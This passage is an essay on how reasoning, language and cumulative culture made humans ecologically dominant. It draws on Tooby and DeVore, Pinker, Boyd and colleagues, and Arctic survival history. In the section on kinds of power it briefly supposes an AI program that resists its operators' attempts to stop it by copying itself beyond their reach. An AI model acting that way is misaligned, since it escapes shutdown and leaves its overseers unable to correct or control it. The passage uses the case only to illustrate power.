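# Cognition as the basis of human survival, and the shift of power from strength to intelligence

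## The claim and the terms it uses

Humans dominate many animals that are larger, faster and stronger. An unarmed adult has no claws, horns, venom or thick hide, and would lose most contests of force or speed with a large predator. Yet people live on every continent and have domesticated hundreds of plant and animal species. Their population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, according to Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). The usual explanation is that humans reason, talk and learn from one another better than other animals do, and that these abilities do for them what teeth and muscle do for a lion. Many people add that intelligence later replaced physical strength as the source of power among humans too. Some now extend the idea to machines, which might gain power over people by out-thinking them.

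Klotz calls the biological part of this claim the "standard narrative" and doubts much of what people conclude from it. He still accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that general intelligence gives them extraordinary means of achieving their goals. The disagreement is mostly about how intelligence produced dominance and how widely the lesson applies.

### The four links

As an argument the explanation has four links.

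1. Reasoning defeats the defences of other species. A plant's poison or an antelope's speed is a fixed defence, meaning one that changes only by genetic evolution, over many generations. A person can find a way round it within a lifetime, by cooking the root or setting a snare.
2. Language and shared experience accumulate what people learn. Each generation starts from the knowledge of the last and adds to it, a process that anthropologists call cumulative culture. Because language passes information on so efficiently, groups can change their behaviour faster than natural selection could change their bodies, as *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) argues.
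3. Humans thereby leave the position that their bodies would give them in the food web.
4. Intelligence then outweighs strength among people, and perhaps between people and machines.

The list follows the order of the argument, and the events may have happened in a different order. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that as early humans came to live by foraging and to depend on skills learned from others, selection favoured those who learned and cooperated well. Advanced cognition would then be a result of culture at least as much as its cause. The evidence is that most of the mental capacities once thought to explain human culture, such as teaching or grasping what another individual is thinking, have since been found in weaker form in other species. This is consistent with stronger selection for these capacities in humans, but does not prove it. If the proposal is right,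 reasoning and shared knowledge developed together, and it makes little sense to ask which of them alone made human survival possible.

The last link, unlike the first three, is about power among people. Nearly every adult human has language and can reason about causes, so people share the abilities that separate them from lions. A difference in intelligence might decide a contest between two people or two states, but so might numbers, weapons, wealth or law. The first three links don't establish which of these matters most, and extending the claim to machines requires separate evidence.

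### Food web and trophic level

A food web is the network of who eats whom in an ecosystem. Ecologists describe a species' position in it by a number, the trophic level, which is 1 for plants and reaches about 5 for top predators. An animal's level is one more than the average level of its food, with each food counted by its share of the diet:

TL = 1 + Σ (pⱼ × TLⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of food j in the diet and TLⱼ is that food's trophic level. A zebra that eats only grass has a trophic level of 1 + 1 = 2, and a predator that ate only zebras would have a level of 3. An omnivore that gets half its food from plants and half from plant-eaters has a level of 1 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 2.5.

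A species' trophic level depends on what it eats and doesn't show how often it is eaten. An adult elephant is at level 2 and has little to fear from predators, while many small fish are at higher levels and are eaten by larger fish. Trophic level also leaves out killing for reasons other than food, as when shepherds shoot wolves. So "leaving the position their bodies would give them" could mean that humans came to eat from higher in the food web, that fewer of them were eaten, or that they began to remove competitors. Evidence for one of these changes is not necessarily evidence for the others.

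### Intelligence, strength and power

Intelligence here means the ability to reach goals in many kinds of situation by modelling causes and choosing actions. Klotz lists the main alternative definitions. Psychologists who study test scores mean the *g* factor, a statistical measure of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Some computer scientists mean an agent's capacity to achieve goals across different environments, while others mean how efficiently a system learns new skills. Klotz rejects the assumption behind all of these, that intelligence is a property a mind has regardless of its circumstances. In his view, we call a creature intelligent based on how it handles particular situations, and the value of its intelligence depends on which situations it meets.

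It is also unclear whose intelligence the claim refers to. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the word for a "loose cluster of abilities" that includes planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, and describes humans as able to transform the world collectively, using the culture and technology they inherit. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) puts even less weight on the individual. It attributes human achievement more to aids such as vocabulary, which gives every speaker categories that other people worked out, than to the power of individual minds. If "intelligence" covers all of that, including libraries and universities, then the statement that intelligence made humans dominant is hard to deny but not very informative. Evidence could settle the claim if the word meant only what an agent can do with what it knows,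 and inherited knowledge were counted separately.

Bodily strength is the physical force that a person can exert alone and without tools. This includes a punch, but not the use of a spear, a lever, a horse or a hired guard.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes even against resistance, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. This overlaps with the definition of intelligence, since one concerns getting outcomes and the other reaching goals. If a creature counts as intelligent simply because it gets its way, then "intelligence brings power" is true by definition. The two concepts differ because intelligence is also defined by its means, which is modelling causes. A bull that walks through a fence gets its outcome with very little modelling of causes, and a prisoner may understand every lock and still be unable to escape.

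### Three kinds of power

Power over other species means the ability to decide what happens to them. A farmer with a strong enough fence decides where a bull lives, whether it breeds and when it dies, even though the bull may weigh ten times as much as the farmer.

Power over people is the kind of power a judge has over a convicted man, even if he is physically much stronger than she is. Police officers and prison staff carry out her sentence, and most of the public accepts it. Her intelligence may have helped her become a judge, but the sentence would bind him equally if a less intelligent judge had passed it.

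A machine would hold power if its program kept pursuing a goal after its operators had tried to stop it, for instance because it had copied itself to computers they couldn't reach. The power of a guided missile, however sophisticated its electronics, belongs to the people who launch it. Writers on AI are most interested in superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

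The three cases differ in who resists. Bulls do not pass on to their calves what they have learned about farmers. The convicted man has the same kind of mind as the judge and could understand everything she knows. The operators of the runaway program would have language, science, tools and each other, which are all the things the standard narrative credits for human success. A result that holds against cattle may fail against any opponent who can also plan. Klotz objects to a related mistake, in which people treat the success of technologically advanced societies over less advanced ones, within decades or centuries, as evidence of what intelligence is worth to a species over millions of years.

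### Plato, Darwin and Bacon

The best-known ancient version of the claim is in Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC. Protagoras, a teacher who charged fees for instruction in public life, tells Socrates about early humans through a story about gods. Epimetheus has to equip the newly made animals, and he balances their gifts so that no kind dies out. He makes strong animals slow and weak ones quick, and he lets small ones fly or burrow. He gives predators few young and their prey many. When he reaches humans, he has nothing left to give. His brother Prometheus finds them naked and unarmed, and steals fire and the practical arts for them from the gods Hephaestus and Athena.

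With these gifts humans soon have speech, houses, clothes and food, but wild beasts still kill them. They live scattered, and the skills that feed them are no use in a war against animals, because the art of war is part of the art of government, which they lack. They gather into cities for safety, but they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus, afraid that the whole race will perish, sends Hermes with justice and reverence. Hermes asks whether he should give these to a few experts, as with medicine. Zeus tells him to give them to everybody, since cities cannot exist if only a few have them.

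Protagoras shapes the story to defend the Athenian habit of letting any citizen speak on political questions. It is worthless as evidence about prehistory, but it separates skill at making things from the ability to live with other people, which modern statements of the claim often confuse. In the story, humans who have the skill but cannot cooperate remain prey.

Charles Darwin made much the same distinction in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in reply to the Duke of Argyll. Argyll had argued that natural selection could hardly have produced a creature so helpless, with its bare skin, small teeth, slight strength, slow running and poor sense of smell. Darwin answered that these defects were "more than counterbalanced" by the intellectual powers with which humans make weapons and tools, and by the social qualities that lead them to give and receive help. Later biologists kept both parts of this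 answer when they described humans as occupying a cognitive niche, a way of living by causal reasoning and cooperation. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes this niche as having a "cooperative core".

Darwin also suggested that weakness might have helped human ancestors. An animal as large and fierce as a gorilla can defend itself alone and would probably never have become social, and he thought the higher mental qualities would not have developed without social life. He offered this as conjecture, admitting that nobody knew whether human ancestors had been as slight as chimpanzees or as powerful as gorillas, so nobody could tell whether the line had grown weaker. He attributed human dominance to bodily structure, chiefly the hand, as well as to intellect and social life. Monkeys throw stones at their enemies, but the ones he watched could not aim. So even if bodily strength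 matters little, other physical traits, such as the hand, may still matter.

Francis Bacon is usually cited for the claim that knowledge gives power. The third aphorism in the first book of his *Novum Organum* (1620) says that "Human knowledge and human power meet in one", because a person who does not know the cause cannot produce the effect. Bacon meant power over nature. Later in the same book he ranked three ambitions. He called the desire for power within one's own country vulgar, and the desire for one's country to have power over others more dignified but no less greedy. The noblest ambition was to extend humankind's rule over the universe, which he held to depend wholly on the arts and sciences. He thought discovery affected the other two ambitions as well, since he counted gunpowder among three inventions that had changed human affairs more than any empire.

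Bacon's nearest wording to the slogan "knowledge is power", in a religious work of 1597, concerns the knowledge and power of God. The exact Latin phrase first appears in the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan* by Thomas Hobbes, who had been Bacon's secretary as a young man. Hobbes added that this power is small. He reasoned that few people have any science and only they can recognise it in others, so it brings them little standing. Both men could be right, because Hobbes was writing about power among people and Bacon mainly about power over things.

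### A short timeline

The claim is about hominins, the members of the human lineage since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. The dates below are approximate, and several are disputed.

| Years ago | Event | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | The human and chimpanzee lineages separate | Estimates differ by a million years or more |
| 3.3 million | Stone tools at Lomekwi, Kenya | Disputed; some archaeologists doubt the link between the tools and the dated layer |
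| 2.6 million | Simple flaked tools of the Oldowan type | Firm; one Kenyan site may be older |
| 2.4 million | *Homo habilis*, with a brain of about 600 cm³ | Disputed; a jaw from Ethiopia may put the genus *Homo* at 2.8 million |
| 1.9 million | *Homo erectus*, with a brain averaging about 1,000 cm³ over its long history | Fairly firm |
| 1 million | Traces of fire in Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa | Disputed as a sign of regular use; people may have collected natural fire |
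| 400,000 | Fire-making at Barnham, England | A 2025 finding; the practice may be older |
| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* at Jebel Irhoud, Morocco | Widely accepted, though some researchers classify the fossils differently |
| 11,500 | Farming in south-west Asia | Estimates run from about 12,000 to 10,000; other regions began later |

Brain size roughly doubled between *Homo habilis* and living people, who average about 1,300 cm³. This increase is the main physical reason for thinking that intelligence mattered in human evolution, but it matches the rest of the timeline only loosely. Hominins were flaking stone before the large increase in brain size. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from the Indonesian island of Flores, made stone tools with a brain of about 400 cm³, close to a chimpanzee's. Some Neanderthals had brains of 1,500 cm³, larger than the modern average. Darwin warned that nobody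 can judge the intellect of two animals, or two people, by the volume of their skulls.

Farming is even harder to explain by brain growth. If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, about 96 per cent of its history had passed before anyone farmed, and brains did not grow larger in the period before farming began. The warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age probably did much to determine when people started farming, as did the knowledge of plants and animals that foragers had built up over many generations.

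## How reasoning overcomes the defences of plants and animals

In *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, the anthropologists Tooby and DeVore (1987) gave the first step of the argument its modern form and coined the phrase "cognitive niche". The psychologist Pinker (2010) developed their account in *The Cognitive Niche* and used it to explain how people became capable of science.

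### An arms race at two speeds

Almost everything an animal eats is part of another living thing, and losing that part harms it. Fruit is the main exception, because many plants need animals to eat it and scatter the seeds. Animals therefore evolve better ways to eat other organisms, which evolve better defences, in what biologists call an arms race. If antelopes get faster over many generations, slow lions starve and the surviving lions are faster too, which favours still faster antelopes. Many plants have evolved poisons and bitter tastes, and the animals that eat them have evolved livers that break down the poisons.

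Neither attackers nor defenders usually win outright, because both change at the speed of genetic evolution. Tooby and DeVore point out that attackers are also limited because each small step towards a new form of attack has to be useful in itself, or natural selection won't preserve it. By contrast, a person making a snare can cut a cord, bend a sapling and tie a loop, even though none of these steps catches anything until the snare is finished.

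Humans can therefore mount what Tooby and DeVore call "surprise" attacks. These are sequences of actions that the prey has never met in its evolutionary history, and that the hunter chose by working out their effects. A person with a model of causes can reject most bad options without trying them. Flexible behaviour alone would waste most of an animal's effort, because most of the things it could do in a given situation are useless or harmful. Tooby and DeVore credit causal reasoning with opening up thousands of new food species, including burrowing animals, deep roots, shellfish, and plants that are poisonous until soaked or cooked.

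*Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, a later restatement by Cosmides and Tooby, compares a bison with a hunter of the !Kung, a people of southern Africa. The bison finds good grass using senses and preferences that all bison share. The hunter tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of a single local species of beetle, which is toxic only at that stage. Natural selection could hardly build that fact into the human species, because it can only build in rules that hold across most of a species' range for many generations. The hunter can use the fact as long as it is true where and when he hunts. So reasoning lets people use a great deal of local information that genetic evolution can't, as well as letting them act faster.

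Hunters can improve a trap much faster than an animal can evolve a defence against it. Suppose the improvement takes one season, and the animal needs 100 generations of five years each, or 500 years, to evolve the defence. Hunters who make one improvement a year will have made 500 by then, and will have stopped using the original trap centuries earlier.

How well reasoning overcomes a species' defences depends heavily on how fast that species breeds. An insect with a two-week generation goes through 100 generations in under four years, which is one reason farmers have to keep changing insecticides. Bacteria that divide every half hour take about two days. The argument that reasoning outpaces evolved defences is therefore strongest for large, slow-breeding animals and weak for pests and diseases. Tooby and DeVore use it to explain the extinctions that occurred after people moved into new habitats.

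Some defences can also adjust to new threats. Rats test unfamiliar food so well that they routinely outwit people who try to poison them, as Cosmides and Tooby mention in a different context. This ability evolved slowly, but a rat can use it immediately against a new bait.

### The armadillo hunt

Pinker takes his main example from Napoleon Chagnon, an anthropologist who lived among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon rainforest. The Yanomamö hunt armadillos, which have armour and live several feet underground in burrows that can run for many yards and have several entrances. The table gives each stage of the hunt and the inference behind it.

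| What the hunters do | What they infer |
|---|---|
| Look for a cloud of a particular insect at the mouth of a burrow | These insects gather nowhere else, so an armadillo is using the burrow |
| Burn crust from old termite nests at the entrance and fan the smoke inside | This fuel burns slowly and smokes heavily, and an animal in a closed space cannot avoid breathing the smoke |
| Watch for smoke rising elsewhere and seal those holes with earth | Smoke escapes wherever the tunnels reach the surface, and so could the armadillo |
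| Put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement | Sound passes through soil and is clearest directly above its source |
| After several failed holes, push a knotted vine down the burrow and twirl it while others listen | The vine will follow the tunnel, and the knot will make a noise that gives away its course |
| Break the vine off at the entrance, pull it out and lay it on the ground along the line of the burrow | The length of vine that was underground gives the distance to the place where they heard the knot |

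The hunters dug there and found the armadillo at the first attempt, suffocated by the smoke. Its armour had not protected it, and its spare exits had helped the hunters by letting out smoke. Pinker counts informal biology, physics and geometry among the kinds of reasoning involved.

The use of the vine is the best evidence of reasoning on the spot, because Chagnon reports it from a single occasion, after the usual method had failed. The earlier stages look like standard practice, and hunters could have learned all of them from their elders. Some anthropologists argue that such inherited knowledge explains more of human success than individual reasoning does. But a hunter who has learned the whole method must still apply it to a burrow he has never seen. The example shows that foragers have plenty of use for large brains, but it can't show why brains grew, since the Yanomamö have the same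 large brains as everyone else alive today.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, doubted that foragers had much use for such capable brains. He argued that selection gives a species only what it needs. He believed that what he called "savage" life required a brain only slightly better than a gorilla's, yet the people who lived it had one "very little inferior to that of a philosopher". He could not see why natural selection would equip people for law, chess and mathematics when their way of life gave them no opportunity to practise them. Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution.

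Pinker thinks the puzzle is real but rejects the conclusion. He argues that Wallace underestimated how much reasoning foraging takes, as the armadillo hunt suggests. He also thinks people evolved ways of thinking about objects, places, forces and other people's minds because these helped them to get food and to cooperate. They later reused these ways of thinking for abstract subjects such as mathematics and law.

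Everyday language has many traces of this reuse. English speakers say that a traveller went to Istanbul, that an inheritance went to a nephew and that a traffic light went from green to red, although only the traveller moved. They say that a man forced a door and that he forced his brother to apologise. This reuse is helpful because some of the logic carries over. If a box moves from the kitchen to the hall, it is now in the hall and no longer in the kitchen. Likewise, if a house passes from Michael to Lisa, she now owns it and he doesn't, and if a variable changes from one value to another, it has the new value and no longer the old one. Saying that a door would have stayed shut if nobody had pushed it has the same form as saying what would have happened without a drug or a tax, so the idea of force can also serve as the idea of a cause. Pinker regards variables and causes as the basic elements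 of scientific thinking, and grammar lets people combine such simple ideas into complicated ones.

He offers several kinds of evidence. Children make mistakes that they can't have copied from adults, such as asking for some reading "behind the dinner" when they mean after it. In experiments, a simple spatial task interferes with people's thinking about time and possession. Untrained people are also rather bad at abstract reasoning. Their intuitive physics resembles a medieval theory in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out, and in most times and places people have had exact numbers only for one and two. One would expect such difficulties if schools have to adapt minds that evolved for other purposes.

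This evidence makes it plausible that people think about abstract matters partly in spatial terms. Pinker's historical claim, that spatial thinking evolved because it helped people get food, is harder to check. He proposed a genetic test. If natural selection produced these faculties, genes that mainly affect language, reasoning or social life should show statistical signs of selection. He cited FOXP2, a gene whose mutations damage speech and grammar, and ASPM, whose mutations cause an abnormally small brain. Later work on more varied samples of human genomes did not confirm the recent selection that early studies had reported for FOXP2, so this evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2010. Clear signs of selection would count against Wallace's idea that an intelligence guided human evolution, but they wouldn't show that these faculties were selected because they helped people get food.

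### What a large brain costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. Pinker adds that a baby's large head makes birth dangerous and that mothers need a pelvis wide enough to let it through. Such a complex organ is also vulnerable to falls, parasites and harmful mutations.

Tooby and DeVore argue that a slightly larger brain will evolve only if the benefit of the extra intelligence outweighs the demands of growing and feeding the extra tissue. For many animals it won't. A zebra with a bigger brain would have to find more grass, and the added intelligence would not make grass much easier to eat.

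People who depend on learning also take years to produce more food than they eat. Pinker reports data from the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan showing that hunter-gatherer men produce fewer calories than they eat until age 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays level until 45 and then declines gently until 65. Pinker concludes that hunting depends on knowledge, which men acquire during a long childhood and use for decades.

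Strength could also explain part of this pattern. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, say that the foods humans rely on demand strength and coordination as well as knowledge and skill, and a 14-year-old boy does not yet have enough of any of these. Men's output between the ages of 32 and 45 is better evidence for the role of knowledge, because it holds up even though most men become slower and weaker over that period.

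Human brains are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and gorillas, and humans live about twice as long. In *The emergence of humans*, Kaplan and Robson (2002) argue that the two differences evolved together, because a large brain is a heavy burden early in life and brings its benefits late.

Hypothetical death rates show why. If 5 per cent of adults died each year, only 0.95²⁷, or about 25 per cent, of eighteen-year-olds would live to be 45. If 2 per cent died each year, about 58 per cent would. Eighteen years of learning are worth far more in the second population. Skilled foragers may also be less likely to starve, which would lower the death rate and make learning even more valuable. In Kaplan and Robson's model, environments where people have to learn more through practice favour both larger brains and lower mortality.

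### Why hominins

Almost any animal would benefit from working out new solutions to its problems, but only one lineage became so good at it. Energy is one obstacle. Another, which Cosmides and Tooby emphasise, is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An animal with ten possible actions at each step has a million possible plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve, and would starve before it had considered them all. They suggest that humans manage because their general reasoning rests on many specialised abilities, such as tracking objects and guessing what others want, which exclude most possibilities from the start. They admit that how such a mind could evolve remains a deep puzzle.

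Pinker's list of hominins' advantages is similar to Tooby and DeVore's. Primates first evolved grasping hands for life in trees. Without such hands, an animal that could imagine a snare couldn't tie one. Walking upright then freed the hands for carrying, so hominins could bring together materials from different places and take the finished tool, or the meat, somewhere safer.

Meat is so rich in nutrients that it could sustain a larger brain, and catching animals takes more intelligence than gathering leaves. Tooby and DeVore add that open savannah produces much more meat than tropical forest, where the other apes stayed. Group life made knowledge easier to acquire, since one individual's discovery could benefit all its relatives. It also favoured those who could cooperate without letting others exploit them.

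Chimpanzees also have hands, live in groups and sometimes hunt monkeys, so Tooby and DeVore suggest upright walking as a possible difference. It can't have been enough by itself, because hominins were walking upright by about four million years ago, well over a million years before the first large increase in brain size. If upright walking mattered, it was probably a precondition that became useful once other things, such as more meat, were in place.

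Comparisons between species give the list some support. Pinker cites studies in which more intelligent animals tend to have larger brains, eat more meat, live in larger groups and have longer childhoods and lives. Octopuses are intelligent and have grasping arms, which fits the part about hands, but they fit the rest badly because most live alone and die within a few years. Pinker concedes that it may never be possible to explain statistically why hominins in particular took this path, because it happened only once.

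### The band as a hunter

Lions, hyenas and other specialists were already killing large mammals when hominins began to compete with them. Whiten and Erdal (2012), in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, ask how a medium-sized ape managed to join them. They find the cognitive niche a compelling but incomplete answer. They think the successful predator was the band rather than the clever individual, and base this partly on their earlier survey of ethnographies from 24 foraging societies on four continents. Bands in recent foraging societies have a median size of about 30 people.

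Unlike other apes, the members of a human band split up to search for different foods and bring most of what they find back to a shared camp. They also share information, so gatherers who have seen suitable prey can tell the next day's hunters where it was.

Whiten and Erdal think that cooperation on this scale depends on equality. In all but one of the 24 societies, people shared food, especially meat, across the whole band according to need. They had no appointed leaders, and they used ridicule, exclusion and sometimes violence against anyone who tried to dominate the rest. People are more willing to join a hunt if they know they will get a fair share. Cooperative hunting could also lead to sharing, because one family cannot eat a large carcass before it rots, so the hunter loses little by sharing it.

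Cooperation also requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know or believe. Five-year-old children among the Baka, a foraging people in central Africa, can take another person's false belief into account, as children in cities can. Chimpanzees track what a rival has or hasn't seen, but they use this knowledge mostly to compete.

Whiten and Erdal argue that these abilities reinforce one another, and that language and culture strengthen all of them. They acknowledge that direct evidence for these links is hard to find and that their argument rests largely on reasoning. They also accept that recent foragers are a poorer guide the further back one goes, because earlier hominins had smaller brains and simpler tools.

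Whiten and Erdal's "socio-cognitive niche" changes the original account less than the new name suggests. Pinker had already included cooperation and language in his definition, and Whiten and Erdal note that he reached a similar conclusion independently. Tooby and DeVore had written that a social animal would gain most from causal reasoning. People also defeat a fixed defence in the same way in both versions, since someone still has to work out that smoke will show where the exits are.

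If foragers hunt as a band of 30, their success does not show that one clever human is a match for a lion. Thirty people have more muscle than one as well as more knowledge, and evidence that bands hunt well does not by itself show how much each contributes. Equality within the band also becomes part of the explanation, and a clever group may not be organised that way.

Social skill cannot replace causal reasoning in this account. Some researchers have argued that human intelligence evolved entirely through competition within groups, as individuals tried to outmanoeuvre one another. Cosmides and Tooby reply that foragers surpass other species as much in their understanding of plants, animals and materials as in their social understanding. They add that some autistic people have difficulty reading other minds but reason very well about physical causes, which suggests that the two abilities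 are at least partly separate.

The human ability to understand other minds may have begun as a hunting skill. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* discusses aggressive mimicry, in which a predator deceives its prey by imitation, as when a hunter copies an animal's call. Deceiving one's own group works poorly in the long run, because as lies become common, listeners evolve to ignore or detect them. Hunters and prey don't need to trust each other's signals. Early humans may therefore have used this ability mainly to deceive prey, and only later to deceive one another. The proposal is speculative, but if it is right, the ability was another way to overcome the defences of other species.

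## How language and learning from others accumulate knowledge

The Yanomamö hunters who smoked out the armadillo had probably learned most of their method from others, so they could focus on new problems, such as finding the animal in a tunnel full of smoke. This kind of cumulative culture depends on what anthropologists call the ratchet effect. Once a useful change has spread, people tend to keep it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers disagree mainly about how much people have to reason for this to work.

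### What language adds

Many animals learn by watching one another, but they can only watch what is in front of them. A young chimpanzee can see how its mother cracks a nut, but she cannot tell it about a leopard she met at the river yesterday. Pinker lists three kinds of message that people exchange through language: reports of particular events, general know-how, such as how to remove a poison, and agreements, such as a promise to return a favour. All three can concern things that are far away, in the past or not yet real.

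Grammar lets speakers build sentences from parts. By reordering the same words, a speaker can report that a hunter killed a lion or that a lion killed a hunter. Pinker estimates that a typical English speaker can produce or understand at least 10²⁰ different sentences. He assumes about ten possible words, on average, at each position in a sentence, which gives 100 sentences of two words, 1,000 of three words and 10²⁰ of twenty words. Speaking all of these at one every five seconds would take about 16 trillion years, so nobody can have learned them one by one. Foragers had no use for most of these sentences, but it helped them to be able to describe something new, such as an unfamiliar animal or a different kind of trap, and be understood at once.

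Pinker also points out that people keep their knowledge when they share it. If a woman teaches her neighbour to fish, she can still fish herself, whereas giving him a fish would leave her with one fewer. She loses little by teaching him and he may gain a great deal, so knowledge is a good thing to exchange for a later favour. Pinker therefore thinks that language may have greatly speeded up the evolution of cooperation. Language also depended on cooperation, because people gain nothing by sharing what they know with enemies. His point about sharing knowledge holds better for techniques than for facts about particular places. A hunter loses very little by telling others how to recognise an occupied burrow, but telling them where a particular armadillo is may let them catch it first.

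### Bickerton's reverse order

Pinker believes that language, reasoning and cooperation evolved together, each making the other two more useful. The linguist Derek Bickerton argued instead, in *Adam's Tongue* (2009), that language began first and made human intelligence possible.

Bickerton proposed that language began with scavenging. A few hominins who found the carcass of a very large animal could not drive off other scavengers alone, so they had to communicate about it to companions who were too far away to see it. Ants and honeybees do this when they recruit nestmates to food, but wild apes hardly ever do. He thought that a few recruitment signals slowly turned into words. Words then gave the brain stable labels that it could recall without a prompt from its surroundings and combine into thoughts about things that had not happened. On this view, an ape without words could not plan a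 snare, even if it had a large brain.

The proposal would explain why other clever animals plan so little, but it is very hard to test. Cut marks on bones can show that hominins butchered large animals, but not how they called for help. There is some evidence that people can reason about causes without grammar. In 2000, the psychologists Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man whom brain damage had left almost unable to use or understand grammatical sentences. He could still solve simple problems about causes and about other people's beliefs. But he had spoken normally for most of his life, so his case can't show whether someone who never had language would reason equally well.

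If Bickerton is right, nobody could have planned these discoveries without words, so language helped intelligent animals make them as well as pass them on. Pinker's view implies that some causal reasoning was there from the start and that language made it more valuable.

### Whether anyone could survive by reasoning alone

Both of these accounts explain human success largely by what individual minds can do. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) object that even the simplest foraging societies depend on far more knowledge than any member could work out in a lifetime. They call this way of living the cultural niche. They accept, though, that the average human probably plans and reasons about causes better than the average chimpanzee.

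A person stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, would face winter months with average temperatures between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region made their winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with sinew thread and bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. There were no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them with a wick of moss. Inside a well-built snow house, with a long low entrance and skins lining the walls, the temperature could reach 10 to 20 °C.

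Hunting took just as much knowledge. Seals keep breathing holes open in the sea ice, and hunters chose holes under snow because it muffled their footsteps. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, felt its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it again and left a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved, which meant a seal had arrived.

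In summer the hunters needed powerful bows to shoot caribou from a distance, but they had only driftwood, horn and antler to make them from. A short, thick bow made of these materials would snap, so they made bows that were thin from front to back and curved forwards at rest, with a web of sinew lashed along the side that stretches. They probably lashed the sinew rather than gluing it because they had no glue that would hold in the damp cold.

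A clever person might work out any one of these things, but someone stranded in November would have to work out most of them before freezing or starving, with few chances to learn from mistakes.

Two Arctic expeditions illustrate how survival can depend on knowledge learned from local people. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, carrying a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and set out on foot. They all died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the same area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and sought out the Netsilik,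 who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs. He and his crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

Differences in group size complicate the comparison. Franklin set out with well over a hundred men and Amundsen with six, and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed all of Franklin's men in one place. Still, despite ordinary human intelligence and two years of need, Franklin's men did not acquire the skills of their Netsilik neighbours, which Amundsen learned by asking.

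The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are better evidence, because they had lived in the Arctic all their lives. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears other Inuit used for fishing. Their snow houses lacked the long entrance that keeps heat in. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams. They remembered that kayaks and bows existed but did not know how to make them.

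In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the lost tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their declining population began to grow. The design of their later kayaks supports this history. Around 1900 their kayaks were wide, like those of Baffin Island, and they came to resemble the narrow kayaks of west Greenland only over the next half century.

For about 40 years, people who needed bows and knew that bows were possible failed to reinvent them. The group's small size matters here, because it meant fewer potential inventors as well as fewer experts to lose. Boyd and colleagues conclude that superior reasoning alone can't explain how humans adapt to so many habitats. That conclusion is sound, but it leaves open how much reasoning people need to learn from others. A chimpanzee living among the Netsilik would not have learned to build a snow house, so this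 kind of learning depends on cognitive abilities that chimpanzees lack.

### Rogers' result on cheap copying

Defenders of the cognitive niche say that learning from others helps because once one person has worked something out, everybody else can learn it with little effort. Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort would not by itself have made humans any better adapted. They base this on a result that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988.

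Suppose that everyone in a population needs to find the behaviour that suits the current environment, and that finding it brings a benefit b. Learners always work it out for themselves, but the effort reduces their benefit by c, leaving b − c. Copiers avoid this effort by imitating someone picked at random from the previous generation. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and after a change all the old behaviour is wrong. Let p be the share of copiers in the population and q the probability that a copier acquires the right behaviour.

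A copier gets it right only if the environment has stayed the same, which has probability 1 − u, and the person copied was right. That person was a learner with probability 1 − p, and learners are always right. Otherwise the person was another copier, who was right with probability q. Therefore

q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + p × q]

The probability q appears on both sides because copiers sometimes copy other copiers. Collecting the terms in q gives

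q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The table uses b = 1, c = 0.4 and u = 0.2.

| Share of copiers (p) | Copiers earn (b × q) | Learners earn (b − c) | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The first copiers do much better than learners because nearly everyone they might copy has recently observed the world directly. Natural selection therefore makes copiers more common. More of them then copy other copiers, so out-of-date behaviour lasts longer. Copying stops spreading when copiers and learners earn the same, at q = 0.6 and p = 0.625. Everyone then earns 0.6, the same as before anyone copied. The population would be better off with 30 per cent copiers, but it cannot stay there because copiers would still earn more than learners and keep increasing.

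The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In this model, copying is advantageous whenever u is less than c/b, and it then spreads until the average is back at b − c. These copiers are free riders who use information without producing any. Boyd and colleagues report that the basic result also holds in more realistic models, including ones in which people copy their relatives.

People have plainly gained from culture, so they must do something that the copiers in this model don't. Boyd and colleagues suggest three possibilities.

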